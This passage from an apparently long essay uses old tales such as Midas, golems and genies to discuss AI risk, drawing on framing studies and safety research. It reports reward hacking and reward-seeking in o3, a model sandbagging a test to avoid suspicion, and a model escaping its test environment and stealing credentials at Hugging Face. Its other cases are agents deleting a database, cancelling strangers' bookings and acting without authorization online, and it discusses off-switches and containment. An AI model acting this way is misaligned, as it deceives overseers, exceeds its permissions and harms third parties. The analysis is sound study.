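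### "Pandora's box" without Pandora

Of the frames tested on AI in this literature, "Pandora's box" is the closest to the old stories. Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues tested it in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (2021), using an experiment in the March 2020 survey of 1,936 US adults that also asked what came to mind at the mention of AI. Everyone read a short definition of AI and was then randomly assigned to one of four groups. About a quarter read the "social progress" frame, which said that AI "can make people safer, improve lives, and solve many of the world's problems". Another quarter read the "Pandora's box" frame, which said that it "brings many dangers, will disrupt lives, and could spell the end of humanity". A third group read both sentences, and a control group read neither.

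The researchers also varied the pictures. One group saw none, a second saw an Amazon Echo speaker and the logo of Apple's Siri, a third saw two personal robots, and a fourth saw a Terminator, the Skynet logo and Ultron, the villain of an *Avengers* film. Everyone then said how much they supported developing AI, spending public money on AI research, and banning AI altogether. The researchers reversed the answers about a ban and averaged all three into a score from 0 to 4, where 4 is the most favourable to AI.

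Average support for AI was 2.59 after the progress frame, 2.55 after both frames, 2.50 in the control group, which read neither, and 2.41 after "Pandora's box". Only the gap between the progress and Pandora's box groups was statistically significant, so even the Pandora's box sentence, which was about the end of humanity, did not measurably reduce support compared with the control group.

Bingaman and colleagues give the size of the one clear difference as a d of 0.17. To see what that means, imagine picking one person at random from each of the two groups. If scores in both follow bell curves of the same width, the difference between the two people varies √2 times as much as a single person's score does. Dividing 0.17 by √2 gives 0.12, and 55 per cent of a standard bell curve lies below that point. The person from the progress group would thus be the more favourable of the two about 55 per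 cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean that the frames made no difference. (The published averages imply a d closer to 0.20, which hardly changes the answer.)

Pictures had no effect by themselves, but they seemed to strengthen the effect of a sentence that matched them. Support was highest (2.70) among people who read about progress and saw the Echo and Siri, and lowest (2.22) among those who read about dangers and saw the Terminator and Ultron. The gap probably exaggerates the effect, because these are the highest and lowest of sixteen combinations with about 120 people in each. Still, it makes sense that a picture of a killer robot has little effect unless people also read a sentence that helps them interpret it.

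None of this tests the myth. The "Pandora's box" sentence doesn't mention Pandora or her jar, or imply that the danger is irreversible, which is the inference that distinguishes the story from other warnings. The name is again Nisbet's label for a broad storyline, also called "Frankenstein's monster" and "runaway science".

An older version of that storyline did draw on the tales. In *Media Discourse and Public Opinion on Nuclear Power* (1989), the sociologists William Gamson and Andre Modigliani sorted the ways Americans had argued about nuclear energy. In one, which they called "runaway", nuclear power was a genie that people had summoned and could no longer force back into the bottle. In another, "devil's bargain", it brought real benefits but would later do terrible harm. The physicist Alvin Weinberg had also spoken of a Faustian bargain, but he supported nuclear power and thought its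 benefits justified the lasting vigilance it required.

Research on AI has largely dropped the distinction between those two storylines. Someone who thinks of AI as a runaway may see no benefit in it, while someone who thinks of it as a devil's bargain may both want and dread it. A scale from opposition to support would place the second person in the middle, along with people who have no opinion.

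### Echoes and amplifiers

More recent work on AI has used longer messages and actual metaphors, though not mythical ones. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) advises campaigners who want the public to see AI as a matter of bias and social power. It draws on three survey experiments with 7,867 participants, run between July 2022 and March 2023. Most participants read a short message that stayed on the screen for at least 30 seconds, while a control group read nothing.

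FrameWorks Institute tried several metaphors for AI in its surveys and interviews, including an echo, an amplifier, a shredder, a telescope, steroids and a rigged game. Compared with the control group, people shown a message that AI echoes society's biases were less than 2 per cent more likely to agree that biased AI causes harm, too small a difference to count as an effect. Agreement rose by 6.5 per cent when the message was that AI echoes the interests of powerful people. The amplifier metaphor led to a 4 per cent drop in the belief that AI is unbiased.

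The institute recommends both metaphors, but its analysis can't show that they caused the messages' effects. The more successful echo message also included a claim about who holds power. The echo and amplifier messages both explained that AI finds patterns in data and that people's biases affect the results, and readers might have learned just as much from that explanation alone. Another group read a similar explanation without either metaphor, but the institute reports only how each group differed from the control group.

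One plain explanation that the institute found helpful defines AI as a way of finding patterns in data, then adds that it isn't aware or conscious as humans are. In focus groups and interviews, people who had argued that AI thinks for itself and might one day take over seemed reassured by this, and began to talk about AI as a technology that humans control. Only 36 people took part in the focus groups, and nobody compared them with similar groups that had heard something else. Even so, the reaction suggests that their fear depended on believing that AI has a mind of its own, like the genie in the old stories.

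But the reassurance rests on a bad inference. Whether people can control an AI system depends on what it does and whether anyone can stop it, and it can behave badly without being conscious. The OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment in July 2026 did so whether or not it was conscious. A message can correct one misleading picture of AI and leave people with another. The institute itself warns of a different side effect, that people who think of AI as mere data processing may assume it makes no mistakes.

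### Novels, films and the missing experiment

A sentence about echoes is too short to absorb readers much. Researchers need longer stories to test how absorption affects opinion, and the best evidence comes from studies of politics.

The political scientists Calvert Jones and Celia Paris ran three experiments for *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (2018). In the first, some participants read an extract from *The Hunger Games* or *Divergent*, both about young people who rebel against a cruel government, and watched scenes from its film adaptation. They were more willing than a control group, which did neither, to say that radical and even violent political action can be justified. Scenes from a *Fast and Furious* film, which are violent but not about oppression, did not have the same effect.

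The stories did not make people trust their own government less, although critics of dystopian fiction often assume that such stories do. Participants seem to have carried over a specific lesson about what people may do when their rulers are unjust, more than a general gloom. If tales about AI work in the same way, a survey that measures only worry could miss most of their influence.

Research on the *Harry Potter* books is more often cited, but most of it is correlational. In *Harry Potter and the Millennials* (2013), Anthony Gierzynski and Kathryn Eddy surveyed US college students and found that fans of the series were more tolerant and less authoritarian than other students. The books may have changed their attitudes, or tolerant teenagers may have liked the books more.

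Diana Mutz's *Harry Potter and the Deathly Donald* (2016) helps separate these explanations. Mutz asked a national sample about the Harry Potter books in 2014 and about Donald Trump in 2016. People rated Trump two or three points lower out of 100 for each book they had read, after adjusting for party, education and age. Opinions of Trump as a candidate cannot have influenced the answers about reading, because people gave those answers in 2014. But people who finish a seven-volume story about resisting a tyrant may differ from others in ways the analysis did not adjust for.

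*The greatest magic of Harry Potter* (2015), by Loris Vezzali and colleagues, describes an experiment in which 34 Italian primary-school children read and discussed passages from the books over six weeks. Half read passages about prejudice, such as wizards from old families insulting those with non-magical parents, and the other half read passages about other things. The first group's attitudes towards immigrants improved, but only among children who identified with Harry. The absorption account predicts this result, but the sample was very small and the discussions may have mattered as much as the reading.

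If a story changes readers' minds only when they identify with a character, the old tales may be poorly suited to doing so. Readers laugh at Midas and the sorcerer's apprentice or learn from them, but few want to be either one. Tolkien's Frodo is the exception, since readers spend three volumes with him and feel the pull of the ring as he does. A reader could finish *The Lord of the Rings* with a strong sense of what power does to decent people, which the phrase "Pandora's box" doesn't convey.

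There is even less evidence on cultivation, the slow shaping of opinion through repeated exposure to stories. To explain why merely reading about crime made people favour enforcement, Steen and colleagues cite research that links crime in news and fiction to fear of crime. For AI, by contrast, watching science fiction did not predict frightened answers in the 2020 survey. That is only one survey, and it did not cover myths or fairy tales.

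None of the researchers discussed here told people a story about a golem, a genie, Faust or a corrupting ring and then asked what they thought about AI, so any estimate of such a story's effect is a guess from similar cases. Judging by the average effect of metaphors, a passing mention of Pandora's box probably changes support for AI very little. A full tale might have a larger effect, and it might change which remedy people choose more than how worried they are.

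A fairly inexpensive experiment could test that guess. One group would read the old tale of Aladdin, in which the wishes work and the danger lies in who holds the lamp. A second would read about a wish that backfires because it is granted literally, and a third would read the same warning about literal obedience in plain words. A fourth would read an unrelated tale of the same length. Everyone would then choose among clearer instructions for AI systems, a reliable way to switch them off, and limits on who may own them. If the first two groups chose different remedies, readers would have applied each story's lesson to AI. If the second and third groups answered alike, the story would have had no more effect than the plain warning.

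## Wishes and orders carried out to the letter

The lesson writers on AI most often take from the old tales is to be careful what you wish for. They mean the danger of literal obedience, which is easy to confuse with other ways an order can go wrong. Schneier and Raghavan (2026), in *Why AI Needs a “Genie Coefficient”*, use the example of asking a friend to get coffee.

| Failure | What the friend brings | What went wrong |
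|---|---|---|
| Literal obedience | A bag of raw beans | The friend carried out the words and ignored what they were for |
| Misunderstanding | A hot coffee for someone who wanted it iced | The friend tried to do what was meant and guessed wrong |
| Malice | A coffee with salt in it | The friend wanted to spoil the drink |
| Disobedience | Nothing | The friend did not carry out the order |

The raw beans and the hot coffee are their examples. A clearer order would have prevented the hot coffee, but it would have prevented the raw beans only if the person had thought of them beforehand. It would not help with a friend who means harm or ignores orders.

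Someone can follow an order literally while knowing what the person who gave it wanted. Staff who work to rule in a labour dispute, for example, follow their contracts to the letter even though they know what their employer would prefer.

### What happens in the tales

In Lucian's *Lover of Lies*, a satire from the second century AD, Eucrates recalls travelling in Egypt with a magician who could dress a pestle in clothes and send it to fetch water. Eucrates overheard the spell and tried it while the magician was out. The pestle brought him a jar of water, but when he told it to stop, it kept fetching more until the house flooded. He split it with an axe, and both halves carried water. According to the encyclopedia article *The Sorcerer's Apprentice*, this is the oldest known version of the story, which Goethe retold in 1797 with a broom instead of a pestle.

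The apprentice's broom does not take its order literally, although the story is often used as an example of an order taken too literally. In the translation published in Course of Mirrors' *Science arose from poetry* (2014), the boy tells the broom to "fill the tub for my bath". Goethe's German is looser (water is to flow and pour out for the bath), but a servant who followed either version word for word would have no reason to flood the house. The broom carries on because the boy has forgotten the word that stops it. Eucrates never knew that word, and his clear order to stop had no effect. Both could start their servant but not stop it, which is a different problem from careless wording.

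Midas is a better example. In Ovid's *Metamorphoses*, Bacchus (the Greek Dionysus) offers the king any reward he likes for returning the god's old companion Silenus. Midas asks that whatever he touches turn to gold, and Bacchus grants exactly that. Bread hardens in the king's hand and wine runs down his throat as molten metal, until he begs for release and Bacchus lets him wash the gift away in a river. The daughter who turns to gold in the essay by Raghavan and Schneier is not in Ovid. Nathaniel Hawthorne added her in 1851. It matters more here that Bacchus understands the mistake and grants the wish anyway. Ovid says the god is sorry that Midas did not ask for something better, a line that most retellings leave out.

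In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw" (1902), an old man wishes on a dried paw for £200. The next day a visitor from the factory where his son works tells him that the machinery has killed the young man and that the firm will pay £200 in compensation, exactly the sum he wished for. A holy man had enchanted the paw to teach people that they interfere with fate to their sorrow, so it is meant to hurt whoever uses it. Adding "without harm to my son" would presumably have led to some other harm, because the cause is the paw's malicious purpose rather than the wording of the wish.

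Most of the genies, or jinn, in the *Arabian Nights* are much like people, with religions, families and grudges, and those who serve a master generally do what he means. Aladdin, acting on bad advice, asks the genie of the lamp for the egg of a giant bird to hang in his palace. A literal-minded servant would have fetched it, but the genie flies into a rage and then tells Aladdin that the idea came from an enemy in disguise. The *Nights* do include a man whose three wishes go wrong, but heaven grants them, not a jinni. The genie who exploits a badly worded wish seems to be mostly a modern figure, found in jokes, television comedy and role-playing games.

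### The golem that carried water

Raghavan and Schneier also list the golem, the clay servant of Jewish legend, among the creatures that grant a wish exactly as worded. *The Golem Legend and the Enigma of Facebook* (Ambrus, 2020) describes the golem of the Polish and Prague tales as a perfect servant with no intentions of its own, not even to do harm. But the danger in those tales does not come from how orders are worded. In the fullest early account, which a Christian scholar wrote down in the seventeenth century, the golem does the housework without complaint but grows every day, and when its maker finally turns it back into mud, the mud falls on him and crushes him.

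Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) brought the literal-minded golem into the debate about AI in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*. They named an imaginary all-powerful being the "Golem Genie" because, they wrote, golems in some stories do exactly as told, "for example polishing a dish until it is as thin as paper". They cited Moshe Idel's scholarly history of golems for the general claim, but the dish comes from Terry Pratchett's comic fantasy novel *Feet of Clay* (1996). One commenter on *Draft of Muehlhauser & Helm, ‘The Singularity and Machine Ethics’* found the golem genie forced and doubted that it clarified anything.

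One golem story does fit. In 1909 Yudl Rosenberg, an Orthodox rabbi in Warsaw, published a book of tales about the golem of Prague. Chapter 9 of the Yale University Press English edition is "How Yossele the Golem Carried Water for Passover", which Katz (2008) retells in *The Golem and the Passover Connection*. The rabbi's wife, worn out by her preparations, wants the golem to fill a barrel in the kitchen. She tells him to pour water from the bucket into it and lies down to rest. Because she told him to pour and not to fill, he keeps pouring after the barrel overflows. She cannot stop him and has to run for her husband.

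The tale is newer than it looks. Leiman (2002), in *The Adventure of the Maharal of Prague in London*, calls the book a literary hoax, since Rosenberg wrote it and passed it off as an eyewitness account by the rabbi's son-in-law. *Golem Revival*, an article from the US National Endowment for the Humanities, explains that Rosenberg needed the disguise because his community considered fiction frivolous. The chapter therefore appeared 112 years after Goethe's ballad, which it closely resembles. In both, an underling orders a household chore, a flood follows, and only the master can end it.

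The golem legend is unlikely to have inspired Goethe's poem, although some writers believe it did. An article in The Jewish Press (2014) passes on a report that Goethe heard about the golem on a visit to the Prague ghetto, and Schäfer (2016), in *The Golem in Berlin*, calls the sorcerer's apprentice "a direct descendant" of the housework episode. But Ambrus places the legend's move from Poland to Prague in the first third of the nineteenth century, after Goethe had published. Gelbin (2021), in *The Golem*, traces the idea that the golem inspired Goethe to Jewish authors of the 1840s, who thought highly of him, and considers his poem an obvious model for later golem tales. Lucian's story also already had the water, the flood and the axe, so Goethe did not need the golem legend as a source.

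So Rosenberg's chapter probably echoes Goethe, directly or through other tales. This doesn't affect any conclusion about AI, but it weakens the claim by Raghavan and Schneier that the same warning has appeared in every culture for thousands of years. Several of the supposedly separate warnings are the same story, which passed from Lucian to Goethe and then, it seems, from Goethe to Rosenberg, a rabbi in Warsaw.

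### From magic to machines

Norbert Wiener used the motif to make an argument about computers. In a 1960 *Science* article, he observed that magic is literal-minded in many tales, retold "The Monkey's Paw" as an example, and imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output. Its owner could go bankrupt making bottles that nobody would buy before realizing that production should have stopped months earlier. Wiener returned to the story in *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964). A man who asks for £200 without saying that his son must live will get the money whether the son lives or not, and Wiener expected automation to work the same way. Ambrus credits him with the first explicit use of the golem to explain a new technology, although the book mentions the golem only twice.

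This was true of the computers of Wiener's day. A program did what its text specified, and the machine could not supply anything the text left out.

Later writers extended the argument to machines far more powerful than people. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who objects to treating stories as evidence, replaced the genie with a mindless device that makes a chosen outcome happen by whatever route is available. Someone whose mother is trapped in a burning house asks for her to be far from the middle of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her out. Adding conditions does not solve the problem, because another terrible route always remains. Yudkowsky concluded that no wish is safe unless it contains the whole of human morality.

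Muehlhauser and Helm imagine a Golem Genie that announces it will return in fifty years to collect a set of moral principles, which it will then enforce throughout the universe forever. If told to maximize pleasure, the genie would fill the universe with copies of the smallest possible mind, each repeating one pleasant experience. It would painlessly kill everyone if told to minimize suffering. Muehlhauser and Helm attribute these outcomes to the genie's "superpower", which lets it find methods nobody expected, and its "literalness", which means it recognizes only precise rules.

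In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom changed the argument by pointing out that an AI could understand what its programmers intended and still not do it. An AI with the goal of making people smile might paralyse their faces into permanent grins, even if it knew that its programmers did not want this, because its goal would be what they wrote down and not what they meant. Bacchus likewise saw what was wrong with Midas's wish and granted it anyway. Bostrom uses "genie" for a system that carries out a broad command and then waits for the next one. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, uses "the King Midas problem" for the general difficulty that a machine pursues a fixed objective which people have failed to state fully.

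### Do AI systems misread their orders?

These versions share an argument. Orders are always incomplete, and a servant who does not share the speaker's values fills the gaps wrongly. The more powerful the servant, the more harm this can do.

The claim that orders are incomplete is hard to dispute. Schneier and Raghavan borrow an example from a 1987 book by Terry Winograd and Fernando Flores. One person asks whether there is any water in the refrigerator, and another says yes. The first person cannot find it, because the water is "in the cells of the eggplant". Nobody who asks for water thinks to exclude vegetables, and the list of things to exclude would be endless. People understand each other anyway because listeners interpret words using the situation, earlier conversations and a shared culture.

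The claim that the servant will fill the gaps wrongly was true of Wiener's computers, but it is less clearly true of language models, which learn from enormous amounts of human writing, including the ways people say less than they mean. If someone asks a current chatbot about water in the fridge, it will take the question to be about bottles and jugs. Raghavan and Schneier disagree, writing that grasping the unstated context of a request "is not yet among its skills".

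The incidents they describe don't bear this out. An agent that gets its user into a full gym class by cancelling strangers' reservations has understood exactly what the user wanted. In another case, from April 2026, an agent trying to fix a problem during a routine task at a company deleted the company's database and all the backups. Even the most literal reading of its orders didn't include deleting the database. In the third case, an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment in July and broke into a company that Schneier and Raghavan (2026), in *Measuring the Tendency of AI Agents to Go Rogue*, identify as Hugging Face, which hosts AI software. The model captured security credentials there and ran thousands of actions over a weekend, so that the attack looked like the work of a skilled criminal group. The model needed a good grasp of what a test is for to realize that another company's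 computers might hold the answers.

Schneier and Raghavan distinguish two kinds of genie. Their "Dionysus" genie reads a request too literally and might buy a coffee plantation for someone who wants a cup of coffee. Their "golem" genie does the right thing but tramples everything in its way. (Muehlhauser and Helm, confusingly, use "Golem Genie" for the over-literal kind.) Schneier and Raghavan's examples of the over-literal kind, such as changing someone's phone number to stop spam calls, are all invented. The reported cases of the gym and Hugging Face are both of the second kind. The lost database looks more like a reckless repair.

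That is a small and unsystematic sample. Agents surely misread requests too, but a misreading that leads to a wrong hotel booking is unlikely to make the news. Still, misunderstanding what people meant was not why these agents did harm. One possible reason is what their training rewarded.

### Serving the grader

Developers train many models partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a grader (usually another program) scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The scoring rule is in effect the developer's wish, and training carries it out to the letter, because it strengthens whatever scores well, whether or not the developer wanted it. The result can be reward hacking, in which an AI system scores well on a training or test measure without doing what the measure was meant to capture. For example, a coding model might edit the tests its program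 is supposed to pass. Midas is a good comparison for a developer training a model, but less so for a user typing a request into a finished product.

A model can stumble on such tricks without any notion of a grader. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, studied a further step they call reward-seeking, in which the model works out what the grader rewards and acts on that. This is hard to measure because a model trying to please the grader behaves the same as one trying to do what people want, as long as the grader rewards what people want.

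To separate them, the researchers, who work at OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research, changed what the models believed. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. The first copy's documents described a grader that preferred double quotation marks in computer code and users who preferred single ones. The second copy's documents reversed the preferences. Both copies then wrote code, and the researchers subtracted the second copy's share of programs with double quotation marks from the first copy's. A result above zero means the model's code followed the grader's preference more than the users'.

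The researchers used the choice of quotation marks and two other matters of style because these don't affect how the code runs. They first checked the method on three models deliberately trained to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership respectively, and it correctly identified whom each had been trained to please. Then they applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during one training run. Averaged over fourteen sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader against users and against OpenAI's leadership. When the documents set only users and the leadership against each other, the model's choices changed comparatively little during training.

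In a second test, with higher stakes, the model had promised a supervisor that it would be honest and could finish its task only by breaking that promise. This time the documents described what the grader and OpenAI's leadership each valued.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
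| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Percentages understate the change because a rate near 0 or 100 has little room to move, so comparing odds helps. For the early version, the odds of a broken promise were 40 to 60 in one condition and 24 to 76 in the other, about twice as high in the first. For the late version, they were 87 to 13 and 9 to 91, a nearly seventyfold difference. The late version had broken promises about as often before reading the documents, so it did not learn this from them. Its behaviour changed because it believed that the grader valued honesty.

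None of this resembles a literal-minded genie. In one transcript, a user asks for an odd number, the model notices data suggesting that the grader rewards even ones, and it gives an even number. A literal-minded genie would have given an odd one. The researchers chose that transcript for effect, but in the promise test too, the model's written reasoning often acknowledged the conflict between what people wanted and what the grader rewarded before the model went with the grader.

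The versions of o3 in this study had no safety training and were never released, and the findings apply only to the kinds of task the researchers tried. Released models have the problem too. Højmark and colleagues cite the evaluator METR, which found a higher rate of cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested in the same way. They also cite Anthropic's account of its Claude Mythos model, which obtained a test's correct answers without permission. It then handed in a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks", which shows that it could predict that people would object.

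### Pressing on without permission

Agents also go wrong by treating every obstacle as part of the task. Schneier and Raghavan describe how the programmer Simon Willison asked Anthropic's Fable model to track down a stray scroll bar in a web application. When Willison came back, the model had found the fault, and along the way it had opened browsers, written its own screenshot tool, built a page to reproduce the fault and started a local web server to take measurements. Its persistence did no harm here. People want that persistence in an agent, and it is hard to imagine training it away without making agents less useful.

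In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, Schneier cites figures from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. The institute ran one hacking challenge 122 times with several models. In ten of the runs, about 8 per cent, an agent took unauthorized action on the live internet against real people and organisations. Of the 19 such actions, 17 came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and the other two from GPT-5.6 Sol.

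Schneier calls this "genie behavior", but the label covers cases that need different treatment. The gym agent did something its user had never forbidden, since hardly anyone who wants a place in a class thinks of adding "without throwing anybody out". The order had a real gap, and this is the closest of the reported incidents to the Midas story. Other cases involve disobedience. Schneier and Raghavan mention a test in which AI systems under pressure used tools that their instructions forbade. The genie is the wrong comparison for these cases, because a genie keeps to the exact words of a wish.

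Such tests can also exaggerate. A reader commenting on Schneier's blog pointed out that OpenAI had switched off its models' safeguards before the Hugging Face incident to measure how well the models could hack. The incident is therefore better evidence of the models' abilities than of their usual behavior.

The remaining claim is that harm grows with power. In the tales, power and understanding are separate, so a stronger genie is just as obtuse as a weak one. In language models the two have tended to improve together, which should mean fewer mistakes, but total harm can still rise if each mistake does more damage. Suppose an older agent mishandles one task in a hundred, doing £10 of damage per mistake, and a newer one mishandles one in a thousand, doing £10,000 of damage per mistake. The average loss rises from 10 pence per task to £10.

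How much damage an agent can do also depends on what people allow it to do. Schneier and Raghavan stress the "harness", the ordinary code around a model that controls which tools it can use and when it must check back. When Siri or Alexa misheard a request, the result was merely annoying because neither could do much. Unlike the characters in stories about genies, a company that installs an agent can choose how much power to give it, at least as long as the agent stays within its permissions.

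### Why better wording is not the cure

The old intuition that a stated goal never quite matches the intended one is right. It applies to a user asking for a gym class and, with more serious consequences, to a developer writing a scoring rule. But it misleads by suggesting that a wiser wisher would have been safe. If Midas had exempted food and drink, his bedsheets would still have turned to gold.

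Wishes are hard to put into words partly because they are incomplete. Muehlhauser and Helm quote the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who warned in 1984 against believing that we know what we want and merely struggle to express it. "Our goals themselves are ambiguous", he wrote. Someone who asks an agent to cut a company's costs may not realise they were unwilling to lose something until it is gone.

Clearer wording also cannot fix a failure that the wording did not cause. A clearer request for an odd number would not have changed the answer of a model that was trying to satisfy the grader. Changing what the grader rewards does more, but Højmark and colleagues doubt that it is enough. A model that correctly guesses the grader's preferences scores as high as one that cares what people want, so training does not correct it. The difference may show only when no grader is present.

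Careful wording can still help. Telling an agent to book only an available place would probably have saved the strangers' reservations. Højmark and colleagues also mention a technique called inoculation prompting, in which developers tell a model during training that a shortcut is allowed. This makes the model less likely to learn to go against people's wishes. The technique helps in part, but models trained this way can still learn bad habits.

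The people who made these stories famous in AI mostly looked for remedies other than better wording. Russell proposes machines that start out uncertain about what people want and learn it from how people behave. Their uncertainty gives them a reason to ask before acting and to accept correction. Schneier and Raghavan note, however, that an agent could avoid every genie-like mistake by asking its user endless questions and never doing the job.

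They propose measuring the problem with a "Genie coefficient", which would be the distance between what a reasonable person would take a request to mean and what the agent did. Testers would give agents tempting shortcuts inside a sealed copy of a real system, include some tasks that cannot be done honestly, weight each failure by the harm it would cause and score agents on their worst behaviour. EHO Musings' *The Genie Problem* (2026) objects that people have discussed intent, and tried to measure it, since ChatGPT appeared. The tests by Højmark and colleagues raise a harder objection. Some models recognized that they were being tested and sided with users because they expected the grader to reward that. An agent like that could score well on the coefficient and behave differently in real use. Sealing the copy is not simple either, as the break-in at Hugging Face began when a model left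 a sealed test.

An advantage of limiting what an agent can access is that the limits do not depend on how it interprets its instructions. The gym's booking system let one customer's software remove other customers from a class. If the gym had prevented this, the other customers would have kept their places however the agent read its instructions.

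## Stopping it and calling it back

If limits on what an agent can access fail to prevent trouble, somebody has to stop the agent. People who say that "the genie is out of the bottle", or that a company has opened Pandora's box, usually mean that it is too late to do so, but they could mean any of three things.

| What people may be unable to do | What that means | What it takes with an AI system |
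|---|---|---|
| Switch it off | End it where it is running | Access to the computers it runs on |
| Contain it | Keep it within limits while it runs | Barriers that it cannot break and that nobody will open for it |
| Recall it | Get it back after it has spread | Knowing where every copy is, and having power over whoever holds it |

Someone can lose one of these powers and keep another. An agent that has escaped from its test environment will still stop if staff shut down the computers it runs on. A developer can switch off all its own copies of a model while other people keep running the copies they downloaded.

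### The golem's off switch

People who make golems nearly always know how to stop them. In the Babylonian Talmud, a collection of rabbinic law and stories, a rabbi named Rava creates a man and sends him to a colleague, Zeira. Zeira speaks to the man, gets no answer, and tells him, "Return to your dust!" (translation in Posen Library's *The Righteous Create Beings*, 2025). The man has only failed what Dauber (2023), in *Three Golems I Have Known*, calls a Talmudic Turing test, after Alan Turing's proposal to judge machines by their conversation. He has not hurt anybody or disobeyed an order.

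The Talmud does not call this man a golem. Jewish mystics in medieval Germany gave the word that meaning, and their instructions for making a golem also explained how to unmake it. According to Jewish Virtual Library's *Golem*, an encyclopedia article mostly by Gershom Scholem, the historian of Jewish mysticism, the mystics walked around a clay figure reciting combinations of letters until it came to life. To undo this, they walked the other way, reciting the same combinations in reverse, and it sank down lifeless. In other legends, the makers wrote the Hebrew word *emet* ("truth") on the golem's forehead and rubbed out the first letter, which left *met* ("dead"). In one legend, the golem demanded its own death as a warning against worshipping idols.

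According to Bilski, in *Jewish Mysticism*, the mystics returned a golem to dead matter as soon as they had animated it. This left it no time to become dangerous. Bilski explains that they cared about the act of creation, not about what the creature could do for them. Idel, in *Golems and God*, likewise finds that nobody stressed a golem's practical uses before the legends of the seventeenth century.

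The tale of the golem that grows every day and crushes its maker appears in a letter by the Christian German poet Christoph Arnold, published in 1674. Arnold wrote that Polish Jews made clay servants to do housework. The servants began very small, and their makers erased the first letter of *emet* on the forehead before they grew too strong. But Rabbi Elijah of Chelm let his golem grow until he could no longer reach its forehead. *On the Golem of Chelm* (2011) describes how he ordered the golem to bend down and pull off his boots. When it did, he rubbed out the letter, and the clay fell on him.

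The off switch in this story works, and the golem does not resist. It kneels when told to, even though it is now a giant. Elijah dies because he waited too long. The golem has grown too tall for him to reach the switch unless it kneels, and too heavy for him to survive switching it off.

Jacob Emden, an eighteenth-century rabbi descended from Elijah, told a milder version that he had heard from his father. In Leiman's translation, in *Did a Disciple of the Maharal Create a Golem?*, Elijah sees the golem growing and fears that it will destroy the universe. He pulls the holy name from its forehead, and the golem scars his face as he does so. Dauber draws a broad conclusion from a similar scratch. He argues that nobody can animate a golem without the name of God or control what that name sets loose, so every golem will end in some kind of destruction. A scratch is weak evidence for that claim,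 since Elijah stopped a golem he feared would destroy the universe and came away with only a scar.

Jacob Grimm published a short version of the golem story in 1808, in which the golem may never leave the house alone. Later versions set the story in Prague and linked it to Judah Loew, a famous sixteenth-century rabbi, though nothing known about his life supports the legend. Scholem dated this change to the later eighteenth century, but *The Golem, the Ghost, and the Rose* (Dekel and Gurley, 2025) traces the Prague golem to an 1834 novel by Seligmann Kohn.

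The Prague version that became standard dates from 1847. The University of Oregon's *A folklore legend about power and its limits*, an article about Dekel and Gurley's research, summarizes it. The rabbi animates his servant with a slip of paper bearing God's name, and takes the paper out for every Sabbath. One week he forgets, or gets to it too late, and the golem goes into a frenzy. He calms and tricks it, removes the paper, and promises never to make another. The safety routine fails because it depends on one busy man remembering it every week, not because the golem has outgrown him.

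### Who made the golem dangerous

The golem legend's history affects how far it can be relied on. Gelbin finds that the modern story, in which a servant grows beyond its maker's control, first appeared in outline in Arnold's letter, and that Christian German writers did much to spread it. Some of them were openly hostile to Jews. Johann Jakob Schudt, who retold the story in 1714, treated it as a case of sorcery and "Kabbalist lies". Achim von Arnim, who belonged to a dining club that barred Jews and Jewish converts to Christianity, published a novella in 1812 that portrays a female golem and her Jewish maker as equally greedy and deceitful. A century later, Gustav Meyrink's bestselling novel gave the golem the features of the "Eastern Jew", an antisemitic stereotype. Jewish Review of Books' *Brave New Golems* also credits the story's modern popularity far more to non-Jewish writers than to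 Jewish ones.

Christian writers most likely gave a fixed form to a story of a dangerous golem that Jews were already telling, and some of them used it to make Jews look sinister. The erased letter comes from older Jewish legends, and Scholem found tales of golem servants among German Jews from the fifteenth century. Arnold claimed to be passing on what Jews in Poland said, and Emden had the story from his own family. Gelbin claims only that the modern tales come "at least partly" from Christian accounts.

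Jewish writers have also expressed the opposite worry, that people in danger have no golem to start. In I. L. Peretz's tale from the 1890s, the golem lies under cobwebs in the Prague synagogue and nobody remembers the name that would wake it. Jewish Museum Berlin's *Golem* quotes the journalist Egon Erwin Kisch, who claimed descent from Rabbi Loew and wrote in 1938 that "we could use a golem like that" against the Nazis.

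The oldest versions of the golem legend contain no runaway, so the runaway golem shouldn't be treated as ancient evidence about artificial servants. Some later versions are better evidence of their authors' hostility toward Jews. A columnist who compares AI to a golem today need not share that hostility, but can't use the legend's age to support the comparison.

The legend's lesson applies to AI only if something about AI grows as the golem did. A trained model's parameters normally stay fixed until the developer trains it again, and more powerful models appear because companies choose to build them. But people's dependence on a system can grow a little every day without anyone deciding that it should. Suppose a hospital lets an AI system draw up the staff rota, then order the drugs, then assign the beds, and after three years the people who used to do this work have left. Anybody with the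 password could still switch the system off in a second, but the hospital would be in chaos by the evening because so much now depends on it, much as Elijah was crushed by the clay when he stopped a golem that had grown too large.

The legend therefore supports acting before the golem grows too tall to reach and before its fall would crush you. For the hospital, this means deciding early what would justify a shutdown and keeping enough people who can do the work by hand. The eighteenth-century scholar Elijah of Vilna stopped even earlier. He told a disciple that he had begun to make a golem as a boy but gave it up after seeing a vision.

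The legend is little help with a system that resists being stopped. The story of the jinni is a better guide, because the jinni does not want to go back.

### The fisherman's trick

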